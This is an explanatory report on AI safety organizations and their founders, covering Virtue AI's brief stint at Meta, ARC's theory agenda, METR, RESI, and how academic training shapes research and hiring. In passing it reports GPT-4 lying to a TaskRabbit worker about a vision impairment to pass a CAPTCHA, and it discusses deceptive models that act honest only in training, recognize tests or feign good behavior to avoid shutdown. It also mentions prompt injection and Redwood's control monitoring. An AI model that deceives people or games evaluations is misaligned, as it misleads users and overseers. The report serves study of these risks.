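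## Virtue AI, the Alignment Research Center and other foundings by professors and graduates

Four professors founded Virtue AI in 2024 as a company, although most other Berkeley and Stanford spinouts are charities. They had raised $30 million from investors by April 2025. In June 2026 three of the four joined Meta, where they worked for about three months.

### A benchmark becomes a security company

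Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo had already worked together on DecodingTrust, a 2023 benchmark that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight kinds of trustworthiness, including privacy, stereotyping and resistance to misleading text. Dan Hendrycks was also an author. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on ordinary tests, but it was easier to mislead with carefully written instructions, perhaps because it followed instructions more precisely. The benchmark won an Outstanding Paper Award at the NeurIPS conference, according to *Faculty Profile* (2026), an overview of Li's career.

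Virtue AI said in its funding announcement that its technology "builds directly" on the founders' research, including a prize-winning paper on the weaknesses of AI models. This was probably DecodingTrust. A published benchmark tells a bank very little about its own chatbot, though, so the company sold three products that customers could use on their own systems:

- **VirtueRed** attacks a customer's AI system automatically and looks for more than 320 kinds of risk. One is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the system will read.
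- **VirtueGuard** checks text, images, audio, video and code while the system is running, and blocks material that breaks the customer's rules.
- **VirtueAgent** applies company policies and regulations to AI agents.

Agents are harder to protect than chatbots because they take actions as well as write text. An agent might read a file, call a tool and change a setting, and the steps could together leak private data even if each one looks reasonable. A security system therefore has to follow the whole sequence of actions, according to *为什么是 Virtue AI？*, Leiphone's Chinese article about the company.

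Virtue AI claimed that its guardrails were over 30 times faster than the alternatives and 40–50% better. It didn't say which products it had compared them with, so these numbers are best treated as advertising.

Venture capital firms Lightspeed and Walden Catalyst led Virtue AI's $30 million funding round. That is nearly as much as the total grants to FAR.AI recorded in tax filings over four years. Virtue AI then had 20 employees and planned to have about 50 by the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025). Its customers included Uber, finance and healthcare companies, and several frontier labs.

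Lightspeed has also invested in Anthropic, for which Virtue AI had done work. A security company has good reason to find its customers' weak points, but its investors may not want it to embarrass another company they partly own. Transluce has a similar conflict because it has donors at Anthropic, though it publishes their share of its revenue.

### Three months at Meta

Meta began as a customer. Leiphone reports that other companies were also interested in the team, and that the founders considered their research freedom, their existing customers, and whether Meta would let them influence its main products. Meta's plan for personal agents that could act on behalf of billions of users attracted them. The article appeared before the arrangement failed and is very flattering to Li, so it is better evidence of what the founders hoped for than of what Meta promised them.

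Leiphone called the deal an acquisition, but Axios described it as Meta hiring a team rather than the whole company. Meta and Virtue AI didn't disclose the terms. Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of Meta's fundamental research lab, FAIR.

| Founder | University post | Role at Virtue AI | Role at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
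| Bo Li | Associate professor, Illinois | Chief executive | Reported to Friedman |
| Dawn Song | Professor, Berkeley | Board director | Vice president of AI research |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Assistant professor, Stanford | Chief responsible AI officer | Research at FAIR |
| Carlos Guestrin | Professor, Stanford | Chief scientist | None reported |

Lightspeed's *Virtue AI* lists the company roles. Song had the smallest, a board seat, which normally takes much less time than a management job. A vice presidency at Meta is a far bigger commitment, so it was probably a greater threat to her work at Berkeley than Virtue AI was.

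On 2 October Meta said it was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI. Its spokesman blamed clashing work styles and said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned", according to Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. Those employees presumably included the three founders, whom 전 (2026), in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*, names among the people Meta had hired in June. The explanation is only Meta's side of the story, and "clashing work styles" could mean anything from office habits to a serious disagreement about safety.

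It is unclear what remains of Virtue AI. Guestrin may have stayed, and the others could return. But the company spent the summer without its chief executive and an unknown number of its staff, and customers who relied on its guardrails would have needed someone to maintain them.

The three founders seem to have kept their university posts throughout. 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta* described Song as a current Berkeley professor when she joined Meta, and the Korean report still described her that way in October. Chow's *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone* (2026) reported that the Berkeley research center she co-directs had released a benchmark for AI agents, Agents' Last Exam, that June. TIME's *Sanmi Koyejo* (2026) described Koyejo in August as directing his Stanford lab while at Meta. Schmidt Sciences' *Bo Li* lists Li as an associate professor at Illinois,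 but the page is undated.

None of this shows whether the professors took leave or how much time they had for their students that summer. As far as anyone can tell, they stayed at Berkeley and Stanford but gave their university work less attention for a few months.

### What a charity cannot sell

Investors in a company own shares and hope to sell them for more than they paid, either to the public or to a larger company. FAR.AI is a charity and has no shares, so Meta could not buy it the way it might buy a start-up. If FAR.AI closed, any assets left after it paid its debts would have to go to another charitable purpose, and neither Adam Gleave nor Coefficient Giving could keep them.

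This protection covers a charity's money, software and name, but not its people. Meta hired most of Virtue AI's founders, and it could try to hire Transluce's staff too. A charity may find it harder than a company to keep its staff, because it has no shares to offer them.

The move to Meta also created a problem for Virtue AI's other customers. The company had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, so some of the people moving to Meta may have known about weaknesses in those labs' models. Confidentiality agreements would normally forbid them to use this knowledge, but they would still remember it. A nonprofit evaluator's staff can cause the same problem by joining a lab. Its donors would then lose the people they had been paying for, whereas a company's investors may profit from such a move.

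There is still a good argument for founding a company. Customers who pay for security provide income that doesn't depend on one large donor, and they soon find out whether a product works outside the laboratory. If the move to Meta had gone well, the founders' methods might have protected far more people than a research paper usually does. FAR.AI also aims to get safety research adopted, but it has to persuade the labs from outside.

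The professors also took less personal risk than their employees. Li, Song and Koyejo could return to their universities when Meta ended the arrangement, but an engineer who had left another job to join Virtue AI would probably have had to look for a new one.

### Christiano's search for explanations

Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in April 2021, four years after his Berkeley doctorate. He gave up more security than a professor would have, because he had no faculty job to return to. He left ARC in 2024 to become head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and returned as ARC's executive director in August 2026.

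ARC's research is unusual even within AI safety. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by a visitor who spent two weeks there, mentions its reputation for being "unusually theoretical and abstract". Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, sets out the current plan:

1. Find a mechanistic explanation of a neural network's behavior during training, meaning one that derives the behavior from the network's own calculations.
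2. Use the explanation to predict what the network will do in situations it has not yet met.
3. Use those predictions to give the network a better training objective.

In one comparison, he contrasts neural networks with balls bouncing around a pool table. A simulation might show that the balls gather on one side, which is surprising at first, but people can eventually work out why from the balls' motion. GPT-5.6's success rate on a set of math problems is easy to measure, but nobody can derive it from the model's internal calculations.

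A single artificial neuron shows what such a derivation would involve. Suppose it receives a random number *x* from the standard bell curve, and outputs *x* if the number is positive and 0 if it is not. To find its average output, a researcher could run it *n* times and take the mean, with a typical error of

error ≈ 0.58 ÷ √*n*

A hundred runs would give an answer that is typically off by about 0.06, and 10,000 runs one that is off by about 0.006. But the researcher could also calculate the average directly from the neuron's rule:

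average output = 1 ÷ √(2π) ≈ 0.399

This takes no runs. In a real network, however, each neuron's output feeds into many others. After the first layer, the numbers no longer follow a bell curve and many of them depend on one another, so exact calculation soon becomes impossible. ARC looks for approximations that account for the dependencies that matter.

ARC judges these approximations against sampling, which means running the network many times. An estimate derived from the network's structure should be at least as accurate for the same amount of computing. ARC reports fairly general methods that can compete with sampling on some mathematical problems. It has also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for small networks with random connections. These networks are a sensible starting point, but they have learned nothing, so success with them would still leave ARC far from explaining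 GPT-5.6.

Explanations would be most valuable where testing fails, for example with the rare behavior that Transluce's investigator agents search for. Testing could also fail if a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Its answers during training would look honest, but an explanation of why they were honest could expose the problem.

The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior. Training finds behaviors by making many small adjustments to a network, and ARC hopes a similar automatic search can find explanations. Christiano puts the chance of this at less than 50%.

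He is somewhat optimistic about the second bet because people have found and explained thousands of surprising patterns in mathematics. This evidence seems weaker than he suggests. A pattern that a person can notice is probably simpler than average, so it is easier to explain. Training can produce behavior that no person would have noticed or invented, and the shortest explanation of it might be almost as complicated as the network itself.

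Even a complete explanation would leave part of the alignment problem unsolved. People could use it to predict that a model will refuse a certain request, but they would still have to decide whether they want the model to refuse.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He regards the research as a backup because he sees only a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. These numbers are guesses by someone who was recruiting for ARC, though they are modest for a recruitment pitch. He also expects that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

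When Christiano returned to ARC, he was also spending one day a week at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which is due to receive Transluce's report on OpenAI's safety tests. OpenAI said that in his government role he would stay out of model evaluations and matters concerning the company, which deals with the most obvious conflict of interest. His board seat is less of a problem at ARC than it would be at Transluce or METR, because ARC no longer tests commercial models.

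### The evaluation team that became METR

ARC tested commercial models for a while. In 2022 Beth Barnes came from OpenAI to start ARC Evals, a team that examined whether AI models had dangerous abilities. OpenAI gave the team early access to GPT-4, and the team checked whether the model could gather resources, copy itself and avoid being shut down.

In one test, GPT-4 needed to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It hired a worker through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, while researchers supervised. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The exchange became famous, but the team concluded overall that the versions of GPT-4 and Claude it tested did not seem able to copy themselves and become hard to shut down.

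ARC's evaluation team became an independent nonprofit, METR, in December 2023. The split made practical sense because ARC's theorists can do much of their work with mathematics and small networks, while evaluators need engineers, a lot of computing power and the cooperation of AI companies. A charity that does both may also find it hard to raise money, because a donor who wants better tests of today's models may not want to fund a theory that will probably fail.

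METR is now better known for testing than ARC ever was, but it is hardly a Berkeley spinout, and even ARC is a doubtful one. Barnes came from OpenAI, and the evaluation work began five years after Christiano's doctorate. Both organizations have their offices in the city of Berkeley.

### Foundings by Russell and Goldwasser

Some professors have founded organizations that take much less of their time than a research lab would. Stuart Russell leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI while remaining at Berkeley, and the role takes some of his time from the university, as editing a journal would. The association held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before an international summit on AI in the same city. It is more like a scholarly society than like FAR.AI or Transluce, because it brings together researchers who mostly stay at their own institutions.

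The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a full research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It lists Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai as its founders. Goldwasser earned her doctorate at Berkeley and later directed its Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. She also spent much of her career at MIT, where Vaikuntanathan is a professor. She won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for her work in cryptography. RESI aims to give AI safety precise definitions and guarantees like those used in cryptography.

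The institute is at an early stage and has not yet chosen its working group leaders. It plans to bring in economists and lawyers as well as computer scientists, host regular visitors, and use AI agents for tasks such as writing and checking proofs. It will publish its ideas early, and says it will help junior researchers get credit for their work. Credit matters if they hope to return to a university, because hiring committees judge them largely by their publications.

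The institute's location and two of its founders' careers connect it at least as closely with MIT as with Berkeley, so it is not strictly a Berkeley spinout. Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to help start it.

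## How academic training shaped the research these organizations do

The founders of the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and Transluce came from university machine learning groups, and their organizations work much as those groups do. The organizations choose problems they can measure on existing models, publish at conferences, and compare each new method with a baseline, a simple existing method. Most AI research is done this way, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the founders' training caused it. Better evidence comes from founders with other training and from the work the machine learning founders did before they came to Berkeley.

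### The cleaning robot

In 2016 much of the public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligence. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, thought that such extreme scenarios encouraged speculation and weren't necessary. They wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today". Their co-authors included Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, and Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley. They imagined a robot that cleans an office and described five ways it could go wrong:

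- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** it gets its reward for a clean office by covering messes so that it can't see them.
- **Scalable oversight:** it can't ask people about every object it might throw away, so it has to learn from a few answers.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out mopping techniques and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
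- **Distributional shift:** it uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

The next step was to turn each worry into something a researcher could test. For side effects, the simplest idea is to penalize the robot for changing its surroundings:

penalty = *d*(current state, starting state)

Here *d* measures how different the two states are. The robot would now leave the vase alone, but it would also resist changes that people made, since those increase the penalty too. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered comparing the future the robot's actions would lead to with the future if it did nothing. This comparison is also flawed, because a robot carrying a heavy box would drop it if it suddenly did nothing. A student could discover both flaws in a small simulation, without needing a dangerous AI.

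Later work at the spinouts clearly addresses three of the five problems. ImageNet-C tests distributional shift, CheatBench tests reward hacking, and Transluce's Docent is a tool for scalable oversight.

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where the technical design went wrong, so their list also left out mistakes made by the people who buy and manage a system. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three of the problems with real cases and looked for what the technical categories missed. The original list has no category for an office manager who buys the wrong robot or ignores complaints about it.

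### From Steinhardt to Hendrycks

Steinhardt and John Schulman helped write both the 2016 list and its successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). The later paper presented problems "ready for research", almost the same phrase as the 2016 list used. Steinhardt was Hendrycks's adviser by then, so this is the clearest sign of a habit passing from adviser to student.

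The academic format also affected what they were willing to write. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside later explained in their Pragmatic AI Safety posts that much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. They then covered many of the same problems for readers already worried about that risk.

Publishing measurable problems was partly a way to recruit researchers, even if those problems were not the ones that worried Hendrycks most. In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that he wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety. He thought that research plans solely about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would never attract that many.

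Hendrycks and Woodside also argued that datasets and trained researchers stay useful longer than methods. New machine learning methods regularly make older ones useless, as deep learning did to most earlier work on image recognition. Somebody who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that still works today, but could have built a dataset or trained researchers. The argument has held up better for training researchers than for datasets. ImageNet was useful for more than a decade, but Humanity's Last Exam was outdated in less than two years.

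Hendrycks and Woodside advised using conferences but had reservations about them. In a 2014 experiment at the conference now called NeurIPS, two committees reviewed some of the same papers, and each rejected 57% of the papers the other had accepted. Hendrycks and Woodside still thought that young researchers needed blunt comments from strangers, and that people wrote better papers when they expected such comments.

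### Rules for a good benchmark

Woodside was the Center for AI Safety's first employee. In 2022 he helped Hendrycks draft the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide to building benchmarks. It has some quite specific rules:

1. Include enough items to detect an improvement of 1%, which usually means a few thousand.
2. Report one overall number, because researchers won't remember a dozen.
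3. Start with a test that current models do badly on, and remove the parts they have already solved.
4. Don't rely on people to grade the answers.
5. Design the benchmark so that it never needs updating.

The first rule comes from sampling error. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, its score is typically off by about

error ≈ √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of one percentage point. The exam also follows the third rule.

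The Remote Labor Index breaks two of the rules. It has only 240 projects, so Claude Fable 5's score of 15.8% has an error of about 2.4 points, and it uses human judges. According to the guide, needing human judges suggests that nobody has a clear idea of what good performance is. That may be true of freelance work, but the center measured it anyway, evidently willing to take on a question poorly suited to Hendrycks's academic habits.

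The center also has a policy against research that makes models safer only by making them more capable in general. The policy comes from an idea that was central to a founder's Pragmatic AI Safety posts.

### Steinhardt's case for measurement

In *Measuring and Forecasting Risks from AI*, Steinhardt argued more broadly that few people want to build harmful AI but nobody knows how large the risks are, and that a measured risk attracts money and political pressure much more easily than a suspected one. He also doubted that better conceptual arguments would persuade machine learning researchers to worry about deceptive AI, and thought examples of deception that became more common as models grew would be far more convincing.

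He counted benchmarks as measurement, but also looking inside a network, tracing which training data influenced an answer, and seeing what happens when two networks are combined. Transluce's research on neurons fits this description at least as well as its evaluations do.

Steinhardt remained interested in forecasting. Posts under his username, jsteinhardt, include a study of how often catastrophes have happened in the past and another on forecasting with language models. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he argued that researchers can't simply extend a trend line, because making a system larger often gives it new kinds of behavior, sometimes suddenly. *More Is Different for AI* contrasts an engineering approach to AI risk, which starts from the problems of existing systems, with a philosophy approach, which relies more on thought experiments. If new behavior can appear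 suddenly, the engineering approach will miss some of it, so Steinhardt's argument leaves room for the philosophy approach.

In February 2026 Steinhardt applied the same thinking to government in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*. Oil and gas companies leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space, and the EU then required satellite-verified standards for imported fuel. Steinhardt hopes public scores for flattery or deception could put similar pressure on AI companies. He also wants to reduce the work that oversight takes, because evaluators at METR often spend months of staff time on a single set of tests. Transluce is working on both goals.

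The comparison with methane is imperfect because an AI model may behave better when it recognizes a test, whereas a leak doesn't change when a satellite is overhead.

### What the organizations published in 2025

A count of recent papers gives a rough check on this. Each paper dated 2025 counts once, under its main product. A paper that mainly supplies test items counts as a benchmark, even if the researchers also ran experiments with it. Where a paper appeared doesn't affect its category, because the lists mix conference papers with other papers.

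The figures for the Center for AI Safety come from its *CAIS AI Safety Research*. The figures for FAR.AI come from the publications on Adam Gleave's profile on its website, so they leave out work he didn't co-author, such as a paper in FAR.AI's *All Publications* on 16 unsolved problems with models that anyone can download.

| Main product, 2025 | Center for AI Safety | FAR.AI, Gleave's publications |
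|---|---|---|
| Benchmark or test set | 6 | 2 |
| Other experiment or analysis of models | 2 | 5 |
| Software tool | 0 | 1 |
| Conceptual or policy text | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** |

On both lists, 80% of the items involve testing, attacking, training or analyzing models. This fits the claim, but the same would probably be true of a typical machine learning department. The difference between the lists is more informative. Hendrycks spent his doctorate on benchmarks, and six of his center's ten items are benchmarks. Gleave worked on attacks, and three of the five experiments on his list are about getting around models' safeguards.

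Transluce also publishes investigations and maintains Docent, so a list of papers would miss much of its work. Transluce lists one governance text for 2025 and two for 2026.

The Center for AI Safety's focus on benchmarks may already be changing. By mid-November 2026 it had listed five items for the year, and only CheatBench was a benchmark. Two were conceptual, including a solo essay by founder Hendrycks on what survival and self-interest could mean for an AI that people can copy or merge. Five items are too few to establish a trend, but Hendrycks's academic background in measurement has clearly not kept him from writing philosophy.

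### Two organizations with other origins

The founders of Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), both in Berkeley, did not come from university machine learning groups. If academic training alone determined what organizations research, their work should look very different from that of organizations whose founders came from such groups.

Some of Redwood Research's writing is hard to imagine as benchmark papers, such as the 2025 blog posts "Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs" and "What's worse, spies or schemers?", both listed in its *Sitemap*. But a blog naturally contains more essays than a list of publications, so comparing the percentage of essays in each would exaggerate the difference.

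Redwood Research is also known for experiments. It introduced AI control, the study of whether safeguards would still work if a model were trying to cause harm. The work began with a thought experiment about a hostile model, which Redwood followed with tests on real models. Its paper on ways to monitor such models was chosen for a talk at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and AI companies have since built on it. Redwood had no machine learning professor among its founders, so this kind of research evidently doesn't require one.

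MIRI fits the claim better. It began working on the alignment of superintelligence more than 20 years ago, when there were no capable models to test, and much of its technical research was mathematical. It has since turned to public outreach, and now says that its efforts failed and that alignment is not on track to be solved in time.

### What cryptographers want from AI safety

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a better second test because powerful models were already available when its founders started it. Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan are cryptographers, trained to prove things. RESI accepts that benchmarks and red teaming are crucial for finding failures, but argues that they can't rule out an important class of failures.

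Some arithmetic helps explain why. If a tester tries *n* random prompts and sees no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about

3 ÷ *n*

A thousand tests without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million conversations. Even this limit applies only if the real prompts resemble the tester's. An attacker looks for prompts that don't, much as Gleave's team looked for positions that KataGo had never learned to handle.

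Cryptographers had a similar problem. Attackers repeatedly broke early codes, and designers patched them. Modern cryptographers instead began by defining what security meant. In one standard definition, an attacker chooses two messages and receives an encrypted copy of one of them. The system is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can tell which message was encrypted noticeably more than half the time. A proof then covers every such attacker, including those using methods nobody has thought of, as long as a stated mathematical problem is hard. Goldwasser helped invent definitions of this kind.

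It's much less clear what the equivalent of two encrypted messages would be for an honest AI. The messages are easy to specify, but people disagree about whether an accurate answer that misleads is a lie. RESI expects definitions and methods to develop together, and hopes impossibility proofs will show when a question needs to change. It also plans to study composition, or whether a guarantee for one model still holds when the model uses tools and works with people.

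RESI has only plans so far, so it can't yet show that proofs will work better than tests. Its founders are looking at the same powerful models as Hendrycks and Steinhardt, but they want a very different kind of evidence. Kalai, the third founder, came from OpenAI, so the match between cryptographic training and the institute's method isn't perfect.

Christiano and Steinhardt both helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," a 2016 paper that proposed experiments. Steinhardt now runs an organization that measures models, while Christiano, who trained in theoretical computer science, is looking for mathematical explanations of them. But Christiano's doctorate hardly determined his career, since he led experimental research at OpenAI between the paper and his current work.

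### Do measurable problems crowd out the hardest ones?

Critics of the measuring approach worry most about an AI that behaves well to avoid being shut down, then misbehaves once people can no longer shut it down. It would score well on every test before that point. A researcher who needs a publishable result will probably choose a problem with clearer data, and an organization full of such researchers may do little work on this one.

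Steinhardt replied to this objection in *Measuring and Forecasting Risks from AI*, arguing that researchers can study similar behavior on a small scale, for example by checking whether models learn to fool human judges who have too little time. He also pointed out that early signs of supposedly unforeseeable events have often been measurable. By December 2005, well before the financial crisis of 2008, subprime mortgages issued only six months earlier already had unusually high rates of late payment.

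The small-scale experiments are a good answer, and FAR.AI's research on lie detectors is similar. The mortgages are a weaker answer because a borrower who misses payments leaves a record, whereas a deceptive AI would try not to.

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) object more broadly that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognized an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. AI models can also recognize tests, and may learn to do well on them without anybody planning it. Gasser and colleagues go too far in claiming that models adapt during evaluation. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, and change only if a developer later trains the model on the results or on similar questions.

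Gasser and colleagues' proposals contradict the center's guide on almost every point. The guide recommends a single number, but they want several, so that a gain in safety can't hide a loss in fairness. They also want every major evaluation to expire unless somebody shows that it still works, while the guide recommends benchmarks that never need updating. Hendrycks and Woodside were trying to attract researchers, for whom a simple and stable target is useful. Regulators need to know whether a score still means anything, so Gasser and colleagues' advice is better for them. That advice also applies to the single average in the center's Risk Index.

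Defenders of experiments reply that theory without tests gave them little to build on. Hendrycks and Woodside compared this kind of theory to computer vision, where talented researchers spent years treating image recognition as applied mathematics without solving it. MIRI's account of its own failure also supports the defenders' argument. But experimenters haven't solved alignment either, despite having far more money and people in recent years. One group's failure is weak evidence against theory as a whole, especially when that group judged itself against a deadline set by the AI companies.

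Researchers learned through testing that models can recognize tests. It would be sensible to use theory to suggest which failures matter and experiments to see whether they happen, as Redwood did with AI control. The center's 2025 list is weighted heavily toward measurement, with six benchmarks and two conceptual texts.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The founders may have had these habits already. Hendrycks wrote his 2016 baseline paper as an undergraduate in Chicago. Neither Dawn Song nor Steinhardt is an author of his first four papers on the Center for AI Safety's list, which include ImageNet-C. Their names first appear in the summer of 2019. Berkeley gave him collaborators and probably more ambitious projects, but he was already measuring how models fail. He may have chosen his advisers because they liked the same kind of work.

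Gleave's work also fits poorly with the idea that advisers pass on their interests. His adviser, Stuart Russell, led a group that studied how machines could infer people's goals. FAR.AI released software for this in 2022, but none of Gleave's ten publications from 2025 is mainly about it. If Russell's group shaped FAR.AI, it did so more through its general standard of research than through its subject.

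**Funders preferred measurable work.** Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, wrote a call for proposals for Open Philanthropy on measuring AI risks, and thought the area could use $10 million or more. Open Philanthropy became a major funder of both the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, so their founders had a good financial reason to propose experiments. The influence of funding is hard to separate from that of academic training, because Steinhardt helped decide what research the funder asked for.

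The preference wasn't exclusive, though. The same funder pays for most of MATS, which also has a theory track. MATS looks for people from mathematics, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and similar subjects for this track, but gives more weight to proven ability to do hard formal work than to degrees.

Language models became good enough to experiment on. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) used an imaginary cleaning robot as its example, but by 2025 FAR.AI could run its lie-detector experiments on real language models. Better models probably explain more of the general move toward experiments than academic training does, because they affected Redwood as well as the university spinouts. They don't explain why RESI's founders, who had even better models available, chose to work on definitions and proofs.

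Academic training seems to have its greatest effect on what founders accept as a good answer. Hendrycks looks for a score, Gleave for an attack that works, and Goldwasser for a proof. Even that difference may shrink, since RESI also plans to test its theories with experiments.

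## Whom these organizations hire

The Center for AI Safety recruits much like a university department, while FAR.AI and Transluce care more about whether somebody can build and run experiments. In *Research Engineer/Scientist*, an advertisement from about July 2026, the center seeks people who have co-authored several papers at leading machine learning conferences. It gives journal articles less weight and warns that people with a mainly theoretical background may not fit. Important research at a leading AI lab can replace the papers, and an exceptional publication record can replace a doctorate.

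### Requirements and pay

| Job | What the employer wants | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Center for AI Safety** | | |
| Research engineer or scientist | Several conference papers, or research at a leading lab | $140,000–200,000 |
| Senior research scientist | Doctorate, five years of research, many first-author papers | $200,000–250,000 |
| **FAR.AI** | | |
| Research engineer | Software or machine learning experience | $100,000–190,000 |
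| Research scientist | Doctorate or several years of research | $120,000–190,000 |
| Senior research engineer | Long engineering record, experience as a mentor | $150,000–250,000 |
| Research lead | Strong research record, prior work in AI safety | $170,000–270,000 |
| **Transluce** | | |
| Research engineer | Experience training and evaluating language models | $250,000–500,000 |
| Governance and policy fellow | Technical knowledge plus policy or legal experience | $200,000–300,000 |

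The Center for AI Safety's advertisement *Senior Research Scientist* (March 2026) is the only one in the table that requires a doctorate without stating an alternative. FAR.AI's *Research Lead* (July 2026) states that candidates don't need one, although the job involves setting a research agenda and running a team. FAR.AI's *Research Engineer* (November 2026) is open to strong programmers who are new to machine learning. Transluce's *Research Engineer* (June 2026) mentions neither degrees nor publications.

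The pay figures for FAR.AI's engineers and scientists come from undated pages on its website (*Research Engineer*, *Research Scientist* and *Senior Research Engineer*), so current offers may be higher.

Transluce's lowest salary for an engineer equals the highest that FAR.AI advertises for a senior engineer and that the center advertises for a senior scientist. Location accounts for some of the gap with FAR.AI, which hires remotely in most countries, whereas Transluce's staff spend four days a week in a San Francisco office. The center's jobs are also on-site in San Francisco, so location doesn't explain its lower salaries.

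Transluce had 20 full-time staff in spring 2026, 14 of them technical, and wanted more than 40, according to its job listing *VP of Engineering*. That job pays $500,000 to $600,000. Paying the 14 technical staff the minimum of $250,000 each would cost $3.5 million a year before benefits, about a third of the $11 million Transluce was trying to raise in its appeal.

Transluce has also offered researchers in mental health, child safety and social science the same $250,000 to $500,000 as its engineers, provided they can work with its evaluation software. Its *Governance & Policy Fellow* position, from about February 2026, pays less. The ideal candidate has worked in government or practiced law, but even for this role Transluce wants academic research experience.

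Redwood Research, whose founders didn't come from university machine learning groups, asks technical applicants for experience with machine learning and software engineering and a deep interest in AI safety. FAR.AI and Transluce look for similar qualifications in engineers, though their founders have doctorates. A founder's degree therefore seems a poor predictor of whether the organization will require one.

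### A week of paid work

FAR.AI publishes the most detail about how it chooses people. Applicants for engineering and science jobs take a 72-minute programming test, have two interviews with technical staff, and do a paid work trial of up to a week. FAR.AI lists the same steps in *Research Scientist*, an August 2026 advertisement, and says there that it is "excited by unconventional backgrounds".

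A would-be research lead goes through a longer process:

1. FAR.AI reviews a portfolio of two or three selected works and a statement of research direction.
2. The candidate has a one-hour call with FAR.AI.
3. On a research day of about three and a half hours, the candidate gives a talk to the staff and has two interviews.
4. The candidate works at FAR.AI for five paid days.
5. FAR.AI calls the candidate's references, and a panel decides.

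This process takes candidates about 50 hours over four to six weeks. The advertisements from Transluce and the Center for AI Safety list no comparable steps.

A work trial is the most direct substitute for a doctorate, because the employer sees the person doing the job. But someone with a demanding job or young children may be unable to find five free days, while a doctoral student often can. FAR.AI offers to discuss alternatives.

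### The technical staff at FAR.AI

On 28 November 2026, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* listed 25 technical staff, not counting Adam Gleave and the other leaders. Their public profiles give this picture:

| Education | People |
|---|---|
| Doctorate | 9 |
| Doctoral candidate | 1 |
| Profile lists no doctorate | 8 |
| Background not found | 7 |

The seven people whose education is unknown are Tuomas Oikarinen, Owain Mogford, Jeremy Ceballo, Anna Aden, Rick Korzekwa, Matt Pallissard and Mick Yang. Half of the other 18 have a doctorate. Among all 25, the share is between 36% and 64%, depending on those seven. None of the profiles mentions an abandoned doctorate, but few people would include one.

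The doctorates are more varied than FAR.AI's origins suggest. Six of the nine come from universities outside the United States, and some are in subjects far from machine learning. *Sam Adam-Day* describes a doctorate in logic and set theory from Oxford, and *Lars Yencken* describes one in computational linguistics from Melbourne.

Only three of the 25 have a known tie to Berkeley or Stanford. That is 12% of the whole group, or 17% of those with a known background:

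- Chris Cundy earned a doctorate at Stanford and had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley, according to *Chris Cundy*.
- Ben Plaut has written papers with Russell, and Plaut lists him as senior author on one about training systems to ask for help.
- Jason Koeller has a Berkeley doctorate in theoretical physics. According to *Jason Koeller*, he had already co-founded a battery company before he came to AI safety, so FAR.AI took no safety researcher from Berkeley when it hired him.

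Even if all seven unknowns had such a tie, the share would be 40%. FAR.AI's connection with Berkeley is much stronger at the top. Gleave is Russell's former student, and Mark Nitzberg, the only listed adviser, is the executive director of Russell's center.

Staff without a doctorate can also lead research. Tom Tseng, who lists a master's degree from MIT and earlier jobs as a software engineer, was first author of the 2024 paper on defending Go programs. James Collins lists a bachelor's degree in physics and applied mathematics and now heads research acceleration.

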